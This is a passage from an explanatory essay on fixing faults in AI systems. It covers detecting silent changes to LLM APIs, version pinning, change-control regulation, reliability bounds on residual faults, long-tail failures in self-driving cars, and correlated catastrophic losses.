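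Customers also need to test with the settings they will use. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model behaved worse as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A change to a default setting, like the one in Claude Code, could therefore expose behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from an unchanged model to see how much difference to expect from chance.

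#### Comparing samples of output

An outsider can also look for any change in the answers without judging whether they are right. *You've Changed* (2025) measures features of the text in two sets of answers and uses a standard statistical test to decide whether the sets differ. Newer methods need far less text.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, check whether a model has changed by sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers average them over ten replies from each period and test whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of further training.

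Most APIs don't return these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the reply. The researchers look for inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. If the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and a reply that used to alternate between the two tokens becomes the same every time. An unchanged model can also repeat the same token by luck. With an even tie, three replies to one input will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five inputs in a test only about once in 1,000 tests.

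The table compares methods assuming GPT-4.1's prices and hourly checks. The score is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The two studies used different sets of models, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Method | Study | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 0.88 | $332 |
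| Samples of longer answers | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 0.67 | $146 |
| Probabilities of one token | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Samples of answers, always the likeliest token | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 0.88 | $67 |
| Tied tokens | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 0.90 | $2.20 |

In the 2025 study, the researchers also followed 189 commercial endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, for up to several months. They suspected 37 changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. In 2026, the tied-token method detected eight lasting changes at 53 endpoints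 in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed that in one of these cases Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

These methods can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it did any harm. They can also miss a fault that affects few requests. At the start of Anthropic's routing error, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a test of 15 independent requests had an 11% chance of including at least one of them. Monitoring the API would not have revealed the Claude Code changes, because they did not affect the API.

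*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise test requests and send them to the original model. The tests have become cheap, but customers may not be free to run them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or contain wording about competing products that could discourage it.

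### Keeping an old version

Pinning a version keeps the customer's test results valid, but it also keeps the version's faults. Whether to pin depends on how serious the known faults are and how likely an update is to introduce new ones.

Suppose an update would prevent four serious errors a week at a bank, but has a 20% chance of containing a new fault that would cause 30 errors before anyone noticed. Installing the update untested would cause an average of six errors. Testing it for two weeks first would allow eight errors that the update would have prevented, so the bank does better to install it at once. If the update would prevent only one error a week, the delay would allow only two errors, and the bank does better to test first, provided the tests would catch the new fault.

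The bank can make that choice well only if it knows what the update fixes. If a developer describes a release only as an "improvement", customers cannot tell an urgent repair from a change of tone. Developers could make the decision easier by listing the faults each version corrects and running the old and new versions side by side for a while. In an emergency, they could add a filter in front of the old version to give customers some protection without changing the weights.

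Customers can't keep a hosted version forever. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, although Amazon planned to keep offering it for another 143 days. Most customers also can't verify that a pinned version has stayed the same. But the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm later that it is using an identical copy. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that other companies could do the same.

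### Rules that allow planned changes

Regulators of medical devices have faced the same conflict. Requiring fresh approval for every update would make patients wait longer for repairs, but if manufacturers could change anything without it, the original approval would soon provide little assurance about the product in use.

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method.

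For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan could allow each update only if the program still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. A hospital that bought the program would then have evidence about future versions as well as the current one. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also explain how they will tell users about updates. But a plan can cover only changes that someone foresaw, so repairing an unexpected fault may still require a separate review.

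The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered do not count as substantial.

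These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including keeping technical documentation up to date. Abraham and Bucknall argue that the official guidance on what counts as a substantial modification to such a model mainly covers further training, and leaves out many changes to instructions, filters and other software around the model.

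They propose three levels of duty instead. A large change in what a system can do, or in what it refuses to do, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable shift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Developers would also have to publicly record any change to instructions, filters, routing or similar components within a set time. Under the third rule, Anthropic would have had to disclose the limit on the length of Claude Code's answers even though its own tests had found no harm. They acknowledge that developers might learn to keep their systems stable only on the prompts that regulators use, and suggest changing those prompts regularly or keeping some of them secret.

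## Why fixing faults one by one leaves a rare remainder

Even if every patch worked, broke nothing else and reached every copy, the system would still contain any faults that had not yet caused a failure. Most of these would be rare, since frequent faults tend to show up first. A developer who repairs faults one at a time cannot tell from the failure rate alone whether nearly all of them have been fixed or only a few.

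### A limit on the failure rate

In 1996, the software safety researchers Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program can still be after its developers have spent a given time removing faults. Their result doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes a failure. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) restates the argument and then extends it.

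Take a fault that causes λ failures per hour of use on average, and suppose that engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it is still there after t hours is

e^(−λt).

If the fault is still there, it goes on causing λ failures per hour, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

λe^(−λt).

Frequent faults contribute almost nothing because engineers have almost certainly removed them, and very rare faults contribute little because they seldom cause a failure. The table shows how much the faults in between contribute after 1,000 hours of use.

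| Average time between failures from the fault | Chance that the fault remains | Expected failures in the next million hours, at the rate just after the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

To find the worst case exactly, one sets the derivative of the contribution with respect to λ, which is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), to zero. This gives λ = 1/t. The worst fault is therefore one that causes a failure, on average, once in the time that people have used the system so far. It contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. If the program started with N faults, then

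expected failure rate ≤ N/(et).

Equivalently, the system should run at least et/N hours per failure. This is a limit on an average, so a particular system can do worse. A single fault of the worst kind has a 63% chance of being gone and a 37% chance of remaining, in which case it causes failures at a rate of 1/t, above the limit. With 100 such faults, the result is more predictable, since about 37 will remain, give or take about five.

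### Adding up the hours of every copy

If a repair to one copy reaches all the others, t is the total running time of all the copies. This is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that AI errors are easier to fix. Suppose the 3,000 copies in the earlier example each run for 20 hours a day and their software started with 1,000 faults. After a year, the copies have run for about 22 million hours, and the limit guarantees an average of about 60,000 hours per failure. A single copy that learned only from its own failures would have run for 7,300 hours, and the limit would guarantee only about 20.

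However, a larger fleet does not reduce the number of failures the public experiences. If n copies run for u hours a day, then after d days t = nud, and the limit for the whole fleet is

nu · N/(e · nud) = N/(ed) failures per day.

The limit on failures across the whole fleet doesn't depend on the number of copies. With 1,000 faults, the limit after a year is about one failure a day, whether the fleet has 3,000 copies or three million. Each user of the larger fleet is safer because the same number of failures is spread over more users.

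### What has to be true for the limit to hold

The simplest version of the limit assumes that engineers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure, that removing one fault does not affect the others, and that people keep using the system the same way. It also requires a finite number of faults and an estimate of that number. The researchers later relaxed some of these assumptions.

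Bishop and Bloomfield show that the limit becomes Nd/(et) if a fault causes d failures before engineers remove it. So if a typical fault takes ten failures to repair, the system needs ten times as much use to reach the same limit.

*Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) also calculates how many failures the faults will cause in total. If each failure leads to a working repair with probability p, and nobody uses the system during repairs, the expected total for N faults is at most N/p, however often they cause failures. In one example, an aircraft component has one dangerous fault, which causes a failure every 10,000 hours. The manufacturer sells ten units a month, each in use 60% of the time, and only one failure in ten leads to a repair. The fault should cause ten failures before engineers remove it, or 21 if the aircraft keep flying during a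 three-month delay for repairs. Without any repair, the fault would cause about 790 failures in the first five years.

Estimating N is harder, especially for a trained model. In *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, Bloomfield and Guerra estimate it for ordinary software by tracking how many faults programmers introduce at each stage of development and how many the reviews and tests catch. They say the limit is often within a factor of three to ten of a program's actual reliability, though it can be much further off. Programmers don't introduce a language model's faults stage by stage, so its developer has no comparable way to count them. If engineers find more than N faults, the estimate was too low and the limit no longer holds.

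A change in how people use the system can also make past experience less relevant. Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), studied a program that decides whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. When he tested it mostly on mid-range sensor readings and then ran it mostly on extreme ones, the upper bound on its failure rate rose 346-fold, because the tests had seldom reached the parts of the program that handle extremes. When the tests covered the whole range evenly, the same change in use raised the bound by only about a fifth. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose AI model. If lawyers start using a chatbot to draft wills, millions of hours of use for recipes are weak evidence of how well it will draft wills.

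The most troublesome assumption is that repairs add no new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make a system less reliable by any amount. They think engineers can gain confidence in a repair only after the repaired system has run for a long time without failing. If each repair introduces q new faults on average, engineers will have to remove N/(1 − q) faults instead of the original N, which is a quarter more if q is 0.2, and they will never finish if q is 1 or more. The regressions in trained models suggest that q is not negligible, though nobody has measured it.

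Even so, the limit has done fairly well in practice. Adelard, the consultancy where Bishop and Bloomfield worked, says in its summary of the 1996 paper that industrial and experimental data appeared to agree with the limit, and that breaking its assumptions might matter less over long periods. The limit can also be too pessimistic. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) report that if the faults' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, the guaranteed time between failures is typically two or three times as long.

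### Two systems with the same failure rate

The limit falls as t grows, but it is useful only if N is small enough. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, illustrates this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) with two imaginary self-driving systems. Both start with one dangerous failure per million miles. One has 100 faults, each causing a failure every 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure every 100 billion miles. Both companies drive a billion miles and repair every fault they encounter.

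| | 100 faults | 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per failure at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that a given fault shows up in a billion miles | 99.995% | 1% |
| Faults repaired | Almost certainly all 100 | About 1,000 |
| Average miles per failure afterwards | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |
| Miles per failure that the limit guarantees | About 27 million | About 27,000 |

The company with 100 faults has almost certainly repaired them all. The other has repaired ten times as many, but has reduced its failure rate by only 1%. Driving a billion miles would take nearly ten years at the two million miles a week that Waymo was covering in late 2025.

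The limit of N/(et) is correct in both cases but useful only in the first, where it guarantees at least 27 times the original distance between failures. In the second, it guarantees only 27,000 miles between failures, less than the million miles before any repairs. It would guarantee an improvement only after the cars had driven about 37 billion miles.

A large enough fleet could cover the 69 billion or so miles that the system with 100,000 faults needs to halve its failure rate. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so if all their cars ran this software, they would cover the distance in just over a week. But the cars would also have 50,000 dangerous failures, and engineers would have to make 50,000 repairs. A larger fleet finds faults faster, but each repair lowers the failure rate no more than it would in a smaller fleet. The system with 100 faults needs only 50 failures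 and 50 repairs to halve its rate.

Real systems probably have some faults of each kind. Suppose half of a system's failures come from 50 frequent faults and half from 50,000 rarer ones. After a billion miles, the distance between failures doubles to about 2 million miles, because nearly all the frequent faults are gone. After another nine billion miles, it reaches only 2.2 million. A company that predicted its future safety from its early progress would greatly overestimate it.

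### How rare software faults are

Ordinary software has many very rare faults. In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of faults that customers had reported in IBM's software between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin (2005), a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A customer with one computer would almost certainly never have encountered a given fault of this kind. IBM heard about them through the pooled experience of many customers running the same programs.

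Adams's data probably understate how common such faults are, because he could count only those that had already caused someone trouble. He concluded that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from fixing a few frequent faults, which customers tended to find early. For most faults found later, he thought a typical customer would do better to wait until one caused a problem, because the repairs could introduce new errors.

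Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how progress slows down. Testers ran a military-style command and control system and repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, they could expect it to run for about 289 units before the next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, they could expect about 1,054 units. Total running time had grown nearly 12-fold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. If the N/(et) limit applied and each repair removed one fault, the program started with at least 190 or so faults and still had about 60 or more.

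Models also have difficulty learning from rare events. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why more driving data may do little to make a car safer. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so nearly all the data record uneventful driving. During training, a program estimates how to adjust the model's weights by averaging over many examples. If only one example in a million is relevant to safety, the other 999,999 add only random variation to that average, and this variation can hide the useful part. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng show that excluding the irrelevant examples would reduce the variance of the estimate at least a million-fold.

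Liu and Feng recommend training on the rare events themselves, including near misses as well as crashes, because the model has to learn what works as well as what fails. Someone still has to decide which moments were critical, which they consider difficult. A recording that ends in a crash may show mostly ordinary driving until another car swerves.

Their figure also shows how much driving the N/(et) limit requires when failures can kill. To guarantee no more than one fatal failure per 100 million miles, a company needs to drive about 37 million miles for each potentially fatal fault the system started with. That is 3.7 billion miles for 100 faults and 3.7 trillion for 100,000.

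### Which kind of system current AI resembles

Finding and repairing faults one at a time works well when there are few of them and each occurs often. Of the faults described earlier, the health algorithm's choice of target was of this kind, and the fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall probably was too.

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving as a whole is more like the system with 100,000 faults. He writes that the number of unusual situations is effectively infinite, partly because ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. A car that sees a person with a hand on a stop sign's pole should stop, then drive on when the way is clear. But if the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Every self-driving system has seen people, poles and stop signs in training, but may not have seen this combination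 often enough.

Ordinary features can combine in a very large number of ways. If a street scene can contain 50 of them, there are 19,600 ways to choose three and more than two million ways to choose five. A system that has learned general rules will handle most of these combinations correctly, but the ones it gets wrong could still form a long tail of rare faults, even though every feature in them is ordinary.

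Koopman thinks it will easily take another decade to catch enough of these cases for self-driving cars to handle everything alone, if that is possible at all. He doesn't estimate how many faults any real system has, and his evidence is mostly continuing news reports and recalls. Some of those incidents may have the same few causes.

A developer could get better evidence by logging the first 100 failures before repairing any of them, then sorting them by cause. In Koopman's system with 100 faults, about 37 of the failures would have a cause that appeared only once in the log. In the system with 100,000 faults, nearly all of them would. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the share of failures with one-off causes is a good estimate of the chance that the next failure will have a new cause. A developer that finds mostly one-off causes should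 expect little benefit from repairing them individually.

This test is hard to carry out on a trained model because engineers often can't tell whether two failures have the same cause. If one car drives between cones at night and another does the same in the rain, the company may have one fault or two. The most practical way to find out may be to repair the first and see whether the second goes away.

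### Repairing a whole class of faults

The best reply to Koopman's example is that a developer may not have to repair a trained model one fault at a time. Suppose the 100,000 faults fall into 100 classes of 1,000, and retraining the model on one failure removes its whole class. Each class causes a failure every 100 million miles, so this system improves as fast as the one with 100 faults. N should therefore count the separate repairs the system needs, which may be far fewer than the situations it gets wrong.

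Changing the health algorithm's target was a repair of this kind, and Claude's training on ethical advice seems to have been one too. The updates Sheng and Lu tested also corrected many errors without anyone having to list them. Conventional software has no real equivalent, so Adams's data may make the prospects for AI look worse than they are.

Other repairs, such as KataGo's, fixed only some of the errors in a class. Koopman cites the school bus violations in Austin, which continued despite further training data. He speculates that systems in which a single network learns the whole task of driving are especially hard to correct, because engineers may struggle to identify which data will change a faulty behavior.

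A developer can also try to find a class of faults before the cars meet it on the road. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 summary of one of Koopman's papers, warns that a company that only drives, fails and fixes may never make its cars safe enough. It suggests using the situations the cars have met to think of whole classes of unusual ones. Engineers can then use a simulator to repeat, a thousand times a day, a situation that a real car might meet once in ten years. But Koopman points out in his talk that a simulator tests only what somebody has thought of.

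The system needs some way to stay safe without a repair in situations that nobody foresaw. Robotaxi companies use remote workers. A person who meets something new on the road can often slow down and work out what to do, and a remote worker can do the same for a car. But the car first has to detect that it needs help, and Koopman writes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. The remote worker also needs enough time and information to give the right answer.

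### Large losses and failures without warning

Even when N/(et) is small, it limits only how often failures happen. It counts a scraped bumper and a fatal crash as one failure each. If fault i does damage Lᵢ each time it causes a failure, the limit on the expected damage per hour is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N)/(et),

and one very large Lᵢ can make up nearly all of it. Suppose that 99 faults each do $1,000 of damage per failure and one does $1 billion. After a billion miles of repairs, the limit on damage from the 99 faults together is less than a hundredth of a cent per mile. For the remaining fault, it is 37 cents per mile.

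Repairs protect people best when a fault causes harmless failures before it causes a disaster. In his aircraft example, Bishop assumes that only one dangerous failure in a thousand leads to an accident, because pilots and backup systems deal with the rest. Engineers then expect ten failures but only 0.01 accidents before they remove the fault, so they will probably repair it before anyone gets hurt. If every failure caused an accident, they would expect ten accidents.

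A fault that one event triggers in every copy gives no such warning. Adding up the hours of all the copies helps only if they meet the triggering situation at different times. Suppose a fault causes each of 3,000 copies to fail once in ten years on average. If the copies fail independently, the first failure should come within about a day, and engineers can repair the rest. If a single event, such as a rare kind of solar storm, makes them all fail together, the average wait for the first failure is ten years, and all 3,000 copies fail at once. The failure rate per copy is the same in both cases, but in the second, engineers discover the fault no sooner than they would with a single copy.

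On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze all over the world because a fault in their clock software made it loop endlessly on the 366th day of a leap year. Microsoft had started selling the players in 2006, and 2008 was their first leap year, so two years of use could not have revealed the fault.

A shared event can also overwhelm the people meant to handle rare cases. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections while they waited for remote workers to confirm what to do. A remote worker can easily deal with one dark traffic light, but hundreds of cars may need an answer at once. Koopman argues that companies should plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes, before they experience one.

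Engineers can look for some shared triggers in advance. They could have found the Zune's fault in a few minutes by setting one player's clock to the last day of a leap year, if anyone had thought to try that date.

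## When fixing once outweighs failing together

A shared repair can prevent more harm than the shared fault has already done. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly engineers fix the fault, how often their repairs fail or cause new faults, and whether one failure could do more damage than years of ordinary errors.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model, with invented figures, can compare the benefit of fixing a fault once with the harm of every copy sharing it. Suppose a system makes V decisions a day and a fault makes a share q of them wrong. Each attempt to find and fix the fault takes W days, during which the system makes V·q·W wrong decisions. Each attempt succeeds with probability s and introduces an average of r new faults, which cause errors as often as the original and are as hard to repair.

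Let A be the average number of attempts it takes to remove the original fault and all the faults that its repairs introduce. Engineers always make at least one attempt. With probability 1 − s the original fault remains, which means another A attempts on average, and each new fault also takes A attempts. So

A = 1 + (1 − s)A + rA, which gives A = 1/(s − r).

Each attempt costs V·q·W wrong decisions, so

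expected wrong decisions per original fault = V · q · W / (s − r).

This holds only if s is greater than r. Otherwise, each attempt adds on average at least as many faults as it removes.

Suppose an AI system that makes a million decisions a day replaces staff who made 200 serious errors a day. A fault makes 0.1% of its decisions wrong, or 1,000 a day, and each repair attempt takes 40 days. If an attempt works 70% of the time and introduces an average of 0.2 new faults, engineers need two attempts on average. Over those 80 days the system makes 80,000 wrong decisions, as many errors as the staff would have made in 400 days.

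| Chance that a repair works | New faults per attempt | Average attempts | Wrong decisions | Days for people to make as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 2 | 80,000 | 400 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 5 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 10 | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| 70% | 0.7 or more | No limit | No limit | Never |

Regressions matter more as r gets closer to s. Tripling r from 0.2 to 0.6 new faults per attempt makes the total harm five times as large.

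A long delay before a repair can do as much damage as a bad repair. The biased health algorithm was in use for at least six years before its auditors published their findings. If the fault in this example lasted six years, it would cause as many errors as the staff would make in 30 years, even if the first repair worked perfectly.

The model assumes that the repaired system makes no errors. If it still made 100 a day, it would make only 100 fewer a day than the staff, and would take 800 days to make up for the fault. New faults can also come from other sources, such as routine updates or new kinds of use. If one arrived more often than every 400 days on average, the system would make more errors than the staff over the long run.

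### One very large loss

Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that every copy fails at once and does as much harm as 10 million ordinary errors. The expected harm equals that of 100,000 ordinary errors a year. The staff made 73,000 errors a year, so the AI system would do more harm on average even if it made no ordinary errors. Better patching of ordinary faults can't change that, so the organisation has to make the shared failure less likely or less harmful.

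Halving the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.5% would bring the expected errors from catastrophes down to 50,000 a year. The system would then prevent a net 23,000 errors a year and make up for its original 80,000 in about three and a half years. At a yearly chance of 0.73%, the net reduction would be zero. People can cause catastrophes too, so only the additional risk from using AI should count.

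A system's track record is a poor guide to which side of that line it is on. With a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, a system has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. It would then have made 80,000 errors where the staff would have made 730,000, and would look like a great success. With a 0.5% yearly chance, it has a 95% chance of getting through ten years, so ten good years barely help to tell the two cases apart.

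### Losses without a stable average

That example assumed a catastrophe of known size. For fat-tailed losses, the average itself may be impossible to pin down. Statisticians often describe such losses with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (θ/x)^α,

where θ is the smallest loss and α, the tail index, determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare, so the largest ones add little to the total. If α is 0.7, losses ten times as large are only five times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size then adds about twice as much to the total as the step before, and the steps never end. The average is αθ/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less.

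Such losses are fairly common. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates from many fields. Losses from cyberattacks and similar incidents have a tail index between 0.6 and 0.7. In a study of banks' operational losses, six of eight lines of business had an index below 1. Losses from AI failures may follow a different pattern, but a fault in widely used software could cause the same kinds of damage.

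An organisation that tracks its average loss would see no sign that its method was wrong, since the average of a finite list is always finite. But the average would not settle as more losses came in. With α at 0.7, collecting ten times as many losses typically multiplies the average by about 2.7, mostly through a few sudden jumps.

The world contains a finite amount of money, so no real loss can be infinite. Chen and Wang accept this objection to infinite-mean models, but reply that such models often fit the data better and that capping losses can give varying or misleading results. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and α is 0.7. With a cap of $1 billion, the average loss is about $208,000. With a cap of $1 trillion, it is about $1.7 million. If an AI system prevents $500,000 of ordinary errors for every such loss it causes, it is worth using under the lower cap but not under the higher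 one. With α at 2, the choice of cap hardly matters, because the average loss is about $2,000 under either.

A company's losses are capped at roughly the amount that would bankrupt it. If a fault does more damage than that, other people bear the rest. A system can therefore be worth the risk for the company but not for the public.

When averages are this unreliable, an organisation can compare the probability that people would cause a loss above some size, such as the largest it could survive, with the probability that the AI system would. These probabilities are finite even when the average loss is infinite, but they are still hard to estimate from a record with few large losses.

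### Harm that nobody can undo

Comparing averages also assumes that someone will still be there to benefit later. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) calls a loss that allows no recovery "ruin". Its example is a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the game. A one-in-10,000 risk of ruin may seem acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin.

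Fixing once depends on learning from a failure, so the argument for it is weakest when harm is irreversible. If the first failure is ruinous, the evidence for a repair comes too late. Taleb and colleagues also argue that connections between parts of a system make extreme losses more likely, because failures no longer cancel out or stay local. They cite the 2008 financial crisis, which followed two decades of stable data that had reassured people who relied on the historical record.

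Copies of one AI system can fail together. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI, and each has a small chance of a failure that closes it for a month. If the failures are independent, one hospital closes now and then, and the others take its patients. If all 100 run the same model and close together, none of them can take the patients. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) describes a similar effect in the pandemic. Once an outbreak filled the hospitals, patients with other illnesses lost care too, so the harm grew faster than the number of cases.

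Taleb and colleagues treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can justify any real risk of it. This rule fails seriously when doing nothing also carries some risk of ruin, because both options then have infinite expected harm and the rule can't rank them. It is more useful as a warning about which decisions shouldn't be based on averages. They apply it only to harm that could be irreversible and spread through a whole system, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis where harm stays local. Cost-benefit analysis is clearly the right approach for a robotaxi that scrapes a parked car, but the rule might apply to software that controls a continent's power supply.

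### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

The best-known attempt to weigh early harm against later improvement is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Their 500 scenarios differed in such things as how quickly the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them.

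RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of these scenarios in detail.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with people | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

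In the long term, delaying the release of autonomous vehicles did not save more lives under any of the conditions tested, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early release also saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

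Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve largely by driving, so keeping them off the road slows their improvement. Waiting could match early release only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible in *The Enemy of Good*. Their model did not test this because, as RAND explains, the user sets the pace of adoption and improvement, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the self-driving company Nuro at the time, though RAND said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

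The study also has limited relevance to fixing errors once, because cars that are 10% safer at release have no early harm to make up for unless they later get worse. The harder case is a system that starts out worse than people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that releasing even such cars might save lives overall if they improved fast enough with driving. By the break-even calculation, that requires quick repairs that seldom cause new faults, and no catastrophe large enough to cancel the gains.

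#### What has happened since

Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars can become much safer than human drivers while they are still rare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same places. They had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, though this ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

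Waymo reports a similar 82% reduction in injury crashes over 270 million miles to June 2026. Those miles are less than 0.01% of the 3.3 trillion that Americans drive in a year. At least in the cities where it operates, Waymo has come close to the condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. This strengthens the case for expanding a fleet that is already much better than people, because even the 75% standard might now allow it, and weakens the case for releasing cars that are only slightly better.

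The evidence on deaths is much thinner than the evidence on injury crashes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) gives the American death rate as 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few to measure even a large reduction with any confidence.

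A newer forecast, published in JAMA Surgery, estimated how many traffic injuries self-driving cars could prevent in the United States over ten years, according to Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*. If the cars made up 1% of miles and halved the risk, they would prevent more than 67,000 injuries. If they reached 10% of miles by 2035 and cut the risk by 80%, they would prevent over a million. In *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, lead researcher Armaan Malhotra told Howe that the results were very sensitive to the rate of adoption. The 80% figure comes from Waymo's own data, mostly from big cities, and may not hold on rural roads. The forecast assumes the cars are already safer, so it doesn't show whether later repairs can justify releasing cars that are less safe at first.

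### Fewer deaths and avoidable harm

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to judging driverless cars by their total harm. He imagines that every American car becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that people would accept this, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year, and thinks they would be right not to.

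He calls such a pattern a risk hot spot. Shared faults are especially likely to produce one, since every copy fails in the same situation and may keep harming the same kind of person. In another of his examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths would fall by almost half, but people who couldn't afford the rides would be in more danger. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point about cyclists, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that comparing total risk also leaves out negligence.

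Koopman would require a self-driving car to meet several minimum standards. It should cause no more harm overall than human drivers, and it should not shift risk onto an identifiable group, break road rules without good reason, or have an unrepaired safety defect. Once a car meets every standard, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

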